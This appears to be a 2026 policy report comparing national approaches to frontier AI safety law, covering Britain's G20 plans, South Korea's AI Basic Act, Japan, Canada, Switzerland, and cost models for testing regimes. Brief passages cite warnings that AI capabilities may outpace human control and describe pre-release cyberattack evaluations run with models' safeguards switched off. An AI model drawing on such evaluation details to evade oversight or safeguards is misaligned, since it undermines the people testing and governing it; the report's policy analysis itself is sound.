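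Some evidence supports the investment claim. British companies raised £7.2bn in the first quarter of 2026, led by Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, and Wayve, a self-driving car company. But the EU had not yet begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and its rules on high-risk systems had not taken effect, so the figures cannot show what British firms gained by avoiding them. Ministers also feared that Britain would have to favour European technology suppliers in public contracts. That fear looked exaggerated. Chandler notes that the main EU proposal for such preferences excluded AI and other digital technologies. The food and carbon treaties of November 2026 do not cover AI.

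### Seeking common rules through the G20

Burnham's preferred way around the access problem is to get other governments to act at the same time. At Labour's conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 and to work towards a new global code. On 30 November he named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

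To explain the urgency, Burnham cited a letter from AISI, which warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI was particularly concerned that companies now use AI to build their next models, though it stressed its uncertainty about where this would lead. Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

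Under his third principle, Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, possibly from inside their laboratories. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to submit to independent tests. The two positions are consistent only if Britain wants other countries, above all the United States, to accept such checks before it requires them at home. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, took a position between the two by calling for testing before release to become the norm.

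Unlike a national law, a G20 agreement can include both the United States and China. A developer cannot avoid a rule by leaving Britain if its home government has accepted the same rule. But the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are usually political promises with no means of enforcement. The Bletchley declaration was also a promise of this kind, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. In HC 689, Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which would normally bind the countries that ratified it but would take longer to agree.

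AISI may be the most useful thing Britain can offer in these talks. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If several governments came to rely on its tests, a developer that refused them would disappoint governments whose combined market is much larger than Britain's. But AISI would still have no legal right to see a model, and its help would be useful only while developers kept giving it access.

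## South Korea, Japan, Canada and Switzerland: four other choices on AI law

British ministers fear that Britain would lose access to new models if it passed a national law on frontier AI. South Korea, with an economy about half the size of Britain's, has had an AI law in force since January 2026, so it is the closest thing to a test of that fear. Japan, Canada and Switzerland have asked much less of developers.

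### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Only the EU had passed a comparable general law before. Much of the Act is industrial policy, such as support for data centres and training data. Its duties apply to companies that develop AI or build services on it.

Transparency is the first duty most foreign firms will face, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. A company must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and it may have to label what the AI produces. A game whose characters chat with players can show a notice on screen. Images and videos that users can download need clearer labels, because they may reach people who never saw the notice.

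Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in listed fields such as lending and hiring that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. A company with such a product needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, human oversight and records. If a company is unsure whether its product is high-impact, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the law.

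South Korea's rules for the largest models set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, as California does. To be covered, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of affecting basic rights widely. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both these rules and those for high-impact AI.

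### Borrowing from the EU

South Korea is probably the clearest case so far of the de jure Brussels effect in AI. Like the EU's AI Act, its law regulates AI by use and adds duties for the largest models, but it leaves out the EU law's most demanding parts.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Several, including social scoring | None |
| Sensitive uses | Provider must prove compliance before sale | Provider must manage risks and keep records |
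| Start of the duties on sensitive uses | December 2027 | January 2026, with fines on hold |
| Threshold for the largest models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus other tests |
| Highest fine | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30m won (about $21,000) |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules, so South Korean companies came under similar duties almost two years before their European competitors. The ministry softened the effect by delaying enforcement.

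### Companies with no office in Korea

The Act covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1tn won ($662m) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10bn won ($6.6m) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day
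- an earlier fine for ignoring a ministry order to stop or correct something

These thresholds are a sensible way to spare small suppliers the fixed cost that drives them out of small markets. A foreign start-up with a few Korean customers must give them notices and labels but doesn't have to pay for a representative. The EU's contact-point rule for consumer goods, which led some British firms to stop supplying Northern Ireland, has no exemption for small sellers.

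According to a lawyer's column, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), the representative also submits a large developer's safety results to the ministry and helps keep the documents on high-impact AI accurate. If the representative breaks the law in this work, the foreign company is responsible.

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that South Korea would require both companies to have a local representative. 이 (2026) reports in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that by 7 August 2026 only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and registered it. Google had applied, but the ministry wanted more information, and OpenAI had not completed its registration.

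People in the industry told the same reporter that the companies saw little urgency because they were already talking to the ministry through other channels. Some may also have been waiting for a bill that would change the rules on representatives. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies by the end of the year to hear their reasons and press them to register.

### Small fines, and a year without them

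The penalty gave them little reason to appoint a representative quickly. The fine is a flat 20m won, about $14,000, whether it is a first or a third offence. That is 0.2% of annual AI sales for a company that only just meets the AI revenue test, and a negligible amount for Google.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30m won. Companies that fail to tell users about AI or refuse an inspection can also be fined up to this amount. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20bn about 30,000 times as much for breaching its rules on general-purpose models.

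The ministry's stronger power is to order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But the fine for disobeying is also capped at 30m won, so how well this works depends on how much the company values its Korean business and its relations with the government. A company with a Seoul office and large corporate customers would probably obey, but one that only offers a model to download might think it worth paying the fine to carry on.

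Even these fines are on hold, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year in which it would investigate or fine companies only after serious harm, such as a death. The IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, considers the postponement deliberate. Its *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents as saying that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

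In the law's first year, the ministry has mainly given advice. By September its help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Amazon's cloud business, which as a supplier has an interest in light requirements and delayed penalties, called this approach a useful reference for other governments, but warned that different national rules discourage investment (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

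### Who shaped the Korean law

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave the government's reasoning in September 2026, after the heads of several leading developers had called for slower AI development. He replied that South Korea could not risk slowing down (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*). He argued that a country catching up loses more by pausing than one already ahead, but he also wanted safeguards to develop as quickly as the technology.

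South Korea's budget suggests that the government gives AI development priority over safety. It plans to spend more than 6tn won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30bn won on safety and trust, according to figures obtained by a member of parliament and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The ratio of 224 to 1 exaggerates the difference in effort, because some infrastructure spending may also make systems safer and a testing team costs far less than a data centre.

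While the ministry was writing the detailed rules, CCIA, which represents large American technology firms, objected to the drafts on transparency, impact assessments and how companies would find out whether their AI was high-impact (CCIA (2025)). The ministry kept the decree largely as drafted and refused to suspend the duties, but it promised flexible enforcement, which gave industry more time (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

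The United States pressed South Korea mainly on digital rules other than the AI Basic Act. In a joint trade statement in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The statement mentioned network fees and online platforms but not the AI Basic Act. Domestic industry was probably the main influence on South Korea's choice of a light law. Much of the law's design came from the EU, and fear of a dispute with Washington gave ministers another reason to keep fines low.

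### Rules still unfinished

Korean companies complain more about uncertainty than about cost. In March 2026 the ministry published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI, and in July it published one on the safety of the largest models. It had adopted neither by 29 October, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026). So nine months after the law took effect, developers above the threshold still had no final rules on how to comply.

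The same article describes 19 changes requested by the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business. The federation wants lighter treatment for AI that a company uses only internally, unless it is high-impact. It also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, because the current one might cover software that only predicts a score. And it thinks a company that turns another's general-purpose tool into a high-impact service should be the one to manage the risk.

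Some of the uncertainty could leave people less protected. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, and so owes them no notice under the Act. Applicants who don't know that software assessed their loan would struggle to challenge the result. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading and did not claim that it was correct. British law is clearer here, since a lender that leaves such a decision to software must tell the applicant.

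Members of parliament have proposed bills to tighten or loosen the AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and supervise models that endanger national security, and another would make companies set limits on what AI agents may do. A third would drop the labelling duty for minor uses such as colour correction.

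The amendments passed so far do not toughen the safety duties. Under one that took effect in July, public bodies are asked to consider AI products first when buying (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Another, in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026).

The government has since set a general policy on new AI laws, after members of parliament introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year parliament. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. There is an exception for cases where AI misuse threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위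 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

The first grace period ends in January 2027. In early December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' body, asked for a longer one because the detailed standards were not ready (김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). British chemical companies made much the same argument about UK REACH.

### Japan: a law without fines

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act does not provide for fines. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then advise the companies involved.

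The government's reason was that Japan had fallen behind. An official white paper in 2024 found that 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Ministers acknowledged that many people were uneasy about the technology, but thought existing laws could deal with most harms. They wanted Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, so domestic growth mattered more to them than matching either foreign rulebook. Japanese copyright law already helped by allowing developers, since 2019, to train on copyrighted works in most cases.

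Japan has had more influence through diplomacy. During its 2023 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, it led the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD later invited companies to publish reports on how they follow the code, and several leading American developers did. The reports are public, so even governments with no power to demand them can read them. Much of their content describes what the companies were already doing, so it is hard to credit the code with changing their conduct.

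### Canada: a bill that lapsed

Canada tried to legislate earlier than most countries. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have regulated high-impact systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics objected that the act left basic questions, including which systems were high-impact, to later regulations, and that the government had consulted too few people before introducing it. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session in January 2025.

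Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would not bring the bill back as a whole. He thought Canada had overemphasised warnings and regulation, and pointed out that the United States and China did not want constraints. The government turned instead to a national AI strategy and new privacy legislation. It had already set up a safety institute, like Britain's AISI, in 2024.

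So the bill died for domestic reasons, but the United States seems to have been the biggest factor in the decision not to revive it. The two economies are closely tied, and Solomon spoke in the same month that Canada scrapped its digital services tax to restart trade talks. Jonathan Reynolds made a similar argument in Britain 18 months later.

### Switzerland and the Council of Europe convention

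In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify an international treaty on AI rather than copy the EU AI Act. It will change existing laws where the treaty requires it, sector by sector if possible. Its aims are to keep Switzerland attractive for innovation, protect basic rights and increase public trust in AI. It told officials to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026.

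The Council of Europe opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Canada, Japan, the United States and others helped negotiate the treaty. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

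Countries that join the convention must make sure public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each country may either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks by other suitable means. The convention does not cover national security.

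This flexibility explains why so many governments could sign. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, Canada and Japan in February 2025, and Switzerland the next month. The same flexibility makes the convention a weak tool for frontier AI safety. It has no computing threshold or inspectors, and it gives its members no power to fine a developer. A country could meet its obligations by regulating its own public services well.

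Switzerland's decision not to copy the EU's AI Act does little harm to its exporters, who must follow the Act anyway when they sell AI in the EU. A Swiss copy would not guarantee easier access either, as the country's medical device makers learned when the EU stopped recognising their certificates. Domestic industry appears to have mattered most in the decision.

### What developers have done so far

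No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from any of these countries because of an AI law, and some have expanded. OpenAI opened a Seoul office in September 2025, after the Act had passed, and Anthropic opened one in June 2026, five months after it took effect. At the opening, Anthropic's head of international business called South Korea one of the fastest-growing markets in the world. The company also expected a problem with export controls to be solved soon, according to *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"* (이, 2026). Both companies also have offices in Tokyo, where the AI law carries no fines, so the difference between the two laws has not kept them out of either country.

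These countries provide only weak evidence about the effects of a stricter law. South Korea has not fined anyone, and in the autumn it still had no final rules for the largest models. Canada has no AI law to test, and Japan's gives companies no reason to leave.

Older laws in the same countries have had stronger effects. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the data protection regulator found problems with its handling of personal data. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, after the company changed its practices. In Canada, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under the Online News Act, but kept the rest of its business there.

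There is no sign yet that South Korea's Act has changed what a developer does elsewhere. Developers can easily limit notices in Korean and labels on exported images to one country. The duties on the largest models could have wider effects because they concern the model itself, but a developer already subject to California's law can probably reuse much of the work it does to comply there. The South Korean government might still learn things from the safety results that a published framework would not include. That depends on the ministry adopting its notice, and on OpenAI and Google registering someone in South Korea to send the results.

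## Five ways to design a national AI safety regime

The AI laws now in force outside the EU are too light or too new to show what effects a strict national law would have. A mid-sized state that wants a safety regime therefore has to rely partly on lessons from regulating chemicals, medical devices, food, data and online services. AI differs from those sectors in several ways that affect which lessons apply.

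### How AI differs from the earlier sectors

Defra had to plan for 21,000 chemical substances, and Ofcom for more than 100,000 online services. In AI, only "a handful of companies" build models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A regulator can deal with these companies one at a time, as the CMA does with Apple and Google. They can also spread the cost of an approval over far more sales than the maker of a speciality additive can. But if one of them holds back a model, a country has few substitutes.

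An AI service reaches its customers over the internet, from data centres that may be on another continent, so customs officers cannot stop it at the border as they can a lorry of cheese. To enforce its rules, a national regulator therefore has to rely, much as Ofcom does, on the developer's local offices, staff and paying customers. The lack of a border check also removes the main reward for aligning with a larger jurisdiction's rules. Britain agreed to follow EU food rules so that the EU would stop requiring certificates for British food, but AI exports need no such certificates.

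Developers now tend to launch in most countries at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the source of the 7% and 11% figures in the British debate, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU. A two-month national test would therefore stand out. Britain took four and a half years to restrict lead ammunition, long enough for developers to replace a model many times.

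Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A regulator can trace a faulty hip implant to a hospital, but it cannot recall copies of a downloaded file. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimated that open models match a new frontier capability after about six months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the versions customers use may be smaller.

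Finally, a British ban on lead shot protects British birds because the shot poisons birds where people fire it, but people can use AI in one country to cause harm in another. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. An AI law in a victim's country would probably not have helped, because the attackers did not need anyone's permission there. National rules are better at protecting people from the AI services they use than from AI that someone abroad uses against them.

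### What compliance costs now

The most quoted estimate is that the EU's AI Act could add 17% to the cost of developing an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats it, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces it to work by Laurer and colleagues in 2021. The Act had no chapter on general-purpose models in 2021, so the estimate cannot include the cost of complying with that chapter.

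Compliance cost estimates for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, vary by more than a factor of ten. The Commission's range starts at €23,850, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites a cost of up to €400,000. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated about $600,000 to start and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. A firm with a 10% margin would need $6m of sales to recover the $600,000.

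Estimates for frontier models are much harder to find. The EU's code of practice says only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The Commission estimated that training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If the 17% applied, compliance for a €50m model would cost €8.5m, but there is little reason to expect testing costs to rise in proportion to training costs.

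Running the tests can be cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the National Cyber Security Centre's figure of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. Hiring specialists to design the tests, providing secure access to an unreleased model and delaying its launch probably cost far more.

### Five designs compared

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on the record in other sectors and on what developers already do.

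| Design | Closest earlier case | Cost to developers | Duplication | Risk of withdrawal | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full national licence | UK REACH | High, mainly from delay | Moderate, and rising if others review models too | Highest | Large if the regulator is expert, but little for downloadable models |
| Accepting foreign evidence | CE-marked devices | Low | Low | Low | Modest |
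| Adopting the EU's model rules | Swiss medical devices | Low to moderate | Two supervisors asking similar questions | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| A few extra powers | Fault reports on devices | Low, unless tests delay releases | Some repeated testing | Low for reports, higher for tests before release | Moderate |
| Waiting for an agreement | New hazard classes for chemicals | None yet | None | None | None until governments agree, then possibly the most |

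### A full national licence

Under a full separate regime, no company could offer a frontier model until a national regulator had approved it. UK REACH is the nearest precedent because it also made market entry depend on a file held by a British body. But its chemical dossiers would have repeated EU work, whereas an AI licence would not, because the EU's AI Office can inspect and remove models but does not approve them before sale. This is the best argument for a licence, since the regulator could refuse a model before anyone used it if tests showed that it could help someone make a pathogen and that its safeguards were weak.

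Woodward and Rogoyski report that an American executive order in June 2026 set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. A smaller state that required a licence might therefore be reviewing models that the American government had already examined.

A regulator's fixed costs are also a heavier burden in a small market. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission for frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would mostly cover. If the cost were $30m a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $5m a year before spending anything on its own staff.

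The biggest problem is that a licence binds only companies that apply for one. A hospital would have to wait for approval of a new security tool, while a criminal could download an unlicensed model with similar abilities. The regulator might also fall behind, as HSE did, and ministers would then have to choose between delaying the models and postponing the law.

### Accepting evidence prepared for others

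A national law could require safety evidence but accept the documents developers already write for California, New York, Illinois or the EU. Britain took almost six years to reach this position on medical devices. The argument for this design is that it gives the state a legal right to the evidence, and someone to hold responsible for it, at very little cost to the developer.

The foreign rules differ in their details. New York's deadline for incident reports runs from the developer's "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Rather than add another timetable, a smaller state could require a same-day copy of whatever the developer sends to any of these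 authorities.

That rule would avoid the MHRA's problem with EU device files. The agency depends on European bodies to share what they know, but the duty to send copies would fall on the developer, so no foreign regulator would have to agree. Some developers might still object that each extra recipient makes confidential reports easier to leak.

The main objection is that the state would learn only what foreign legislators decided to ask for. A California Assembly analysis explains that an early draft of California's law required annual audits and allowed time for a "nascent industry of AI auditors" to grow. The final version does not require audits, so a country relying on California would have lost them too. Foreign evidence may also miss local risks, such as safeguards that work less well in the country's own language.

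### Adopting the EU's rules for general-purpose models

A state could instead copy the EU's duties on model developers into its own law. Switzerland copied the EU's medical device rules and lost access to the EU market anyway. The outcome would be less harmful for AI developers, who don't need mutual recognition to keep selling there. For the same reason, copying the rules would bring them no trade benefit, so the case for doing it has to rest on safety.

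That case is fairly strong. The rules are already in force, and the largest American developers, apart from Meta, have signed all or part of the code that explains them. The rules also cover models that a sales-based law would miss. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. According to the policy group interface, developers of open models are exempt from the code's transparency chapter unless their models pose systemic risk. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay up to May 2026, though the Commission could not yet enforce the model rules at that point.

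The harder part would come after adoption, when the smaller state would have to keep its copy up to date and find its own experts to judge developers' answers. Its regulator would also have less influence than the AI Office when asking a company to change a model. Copying the AI Act in full would be a worse choice, since the EU has already postponed and trimmed the high-risk part.

### A few extra powers

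The fourth design leaves most safety paperwork to other authorities and gives the state powers it would otherwise lack: to test a model, to receive reports of serious incidents, and to restrict a service in an emergency. It most resembles Britain's duty on device makers to report faults, which outlasted the compulsory British certificate. The strongest argument for both is that a government would not otherwise hear promptly about failures, such as an AI agent disrupting one of its hospitals.

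Reporting an incident places little burden on a developer and doesn't delay a release. An emergency restriction places no burden on developers until the government uses it, and events in June 2026 showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model at short notice. The burden of a test before release depends on how long the regulator takes. A legislature could limit the delay by giving the testers a fixed number of days, after which the developer could launch.

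The main objection is that these powers often work too late. The harm has usually happened by the time an incident report arrives, and an emergency order does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Stopping a hosted model might leave defenders worse off than attackers. A government would have to be confident that the service was causing more harm than it prevented, and it would probably have only hours or days to decide.

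This design combines easily with the second one. A law could accept foreign frameworks and audits as they stand while keeping its own requirements for incident reporting and testing.

### Waiting for an international agreement

Great Britain has already tried waiting for international rules, on the EU's new hazard classes for chemicals, and gave up in 2026.

Waiting for an international agreement is easier to defend in AI than it was in chemicals, because an agreement could cover the American and Chinese laboratories that a small state's law barely reaches. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty.

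But the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after the first nuclear weapons, and AI developers replace their models within months. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on research into compliance verification and shared protocols than on evaluations. A first agreement might therefore do little to replace national testing.

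A state can also act while it waits for an international agreement, as Britain did with its digital services tax. An AI law could expire when a treaty takes effect.

### When would leaving pay?

This illustration combines a few real figures with invented assumptions. Anthropic had revenue of $16.956bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about $68bn a year at that rate. If a developer of that size made 3% of its sales in one country, roughly Britain's share of the world economy, its sales there would be about $2bn a year.

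If it left, it would lose those sales but save the cost of serving them. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of about $13bn and a cost of revenue of $7.5bn, according to RTTNews, which leaves a margin of about 40%. A 10% margin would be too low here, because the developer has already paid to train the model and would save none of that by leaving. Leaving therefore pays only if

*n × F > 0.4 × R*

where *n* is the number of national evaluations a year, *F* is the cost of each and *R* is yearly sales in the country.

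The 375 releases GovAI counted average about twelve a year for each company. Many were minor updates, so a sensible law might require testing for only two of those twelve.

| Yearly sales in the country | Yearly margin lost by leaving | Cost per test at which leaving pays, with 12 tests | With 2 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $800m | $67m | $400m |
| $100m | $40m | $3.3m | $20m |
| $5m | $2m | $170,000 | $1m |

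If a test cost $5m, the largest developer would stay whether it had to test every release or only two. The middle one would stay only if it had to test two. The smallest would leave in both cases, so keeping it would require an exemption or free tests.

Delay changes the result more than the fee does. If a new model would raise the large developer's sales in the country by a fifth, a month's delay would cost it $33m in sales and $13m in margin, well over the $5m test. Instead of leaving, the developer could keep selling the old model and hold back the new one. Over a year that would cost it $160m, a fifth of the cost of leaving. Apple did something similar when it withdrew an encryption setting from Britain and kept everything else on sale.

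A developer might also refuse a test it could easily afford because it fears that other countries would copy the requirement. If ten countries each required a separate $5m test, the developer would pay $50m for each model.

### Sharing the tests

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that developers will resist repeated evaluations that differ by country. It suggests, as one solution, that national institutes specialise, so that one could test hacking, for example, and another biological risks.

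The institutes already have a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). They have published three joint exercises. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran a pilot in November 2024, a second exercise in February 2025 covered languages and cyber security, and a third that July covered AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the third exercise's cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

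These exercises compared methods but did not make one country's result valid in another. Britain and the United States have come closer to that by working together. In 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 informed both governments. They published it a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the full weights.

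*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that governments start with joint evaluations and "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They would first agree on how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results, and keep records of who tested what and when a review is due. As the Kimi K3 comparison shows, a score from testers who switched off a model's safeguards measures something different from a score for the version on sale, and a regulator that confused the two could ban a safe product or approve a dangerous one.

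Political differences may be harder to settle than differences over testing methods. The American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). But a smaller state could begin without a mutual agreement. Its law could accept a test by any member of the network, as Britain accepts the CE mark, provided the developer handed over the full results. That would spare developers most duplicate testing, although the state might still not get results that touch on national security.

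### Losing models for other reasons

A country can lose access to an AI model even if it has no frontier AI law of its own. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in America. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington gave it "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that international users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

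In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers approved by the Trump administration, according to the Irish Sun's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that all the customers were in the United States.

These events weaken the British ministers' argument that avoiding a law protects access. Britain had no such law but still went without Fable for almost three weeks, although GovAI had found that developers had never delayed the top-ranked model there. GovAI now thinks American national security concerns may be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. The events also give ministers a reason for caution, because a government that has cut off its allies once could do so again in response to a foreign law it disliked.

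Developers also have commercial reasons to delay or withhold products. GovAI identified 68 delays or non-releases in Britain and the EU and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mostly data protection law. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, weak support for a language or an unfinished product. Companies also limit some of their most dangerous models to organisations they trust. CEPS notes that early access to Mythos went to firms such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A water company in a mid-sized country would have been unlikely to get early access, whatever its government's AI policy.

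Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They compare the problem to satellite navigation, where even American allies spent billions on their own system because the United States could switch off GPS. Few states can afford to build their own frontier models, since the cost of training the leading ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

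Open-weight models are a much cheaper form of insurance, though China could also restrict future releases by its companies. But they make a national safety regime harder to enforce. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a foreign government cuts off the alternatives, and its own government would find it just as hard to take the model away.
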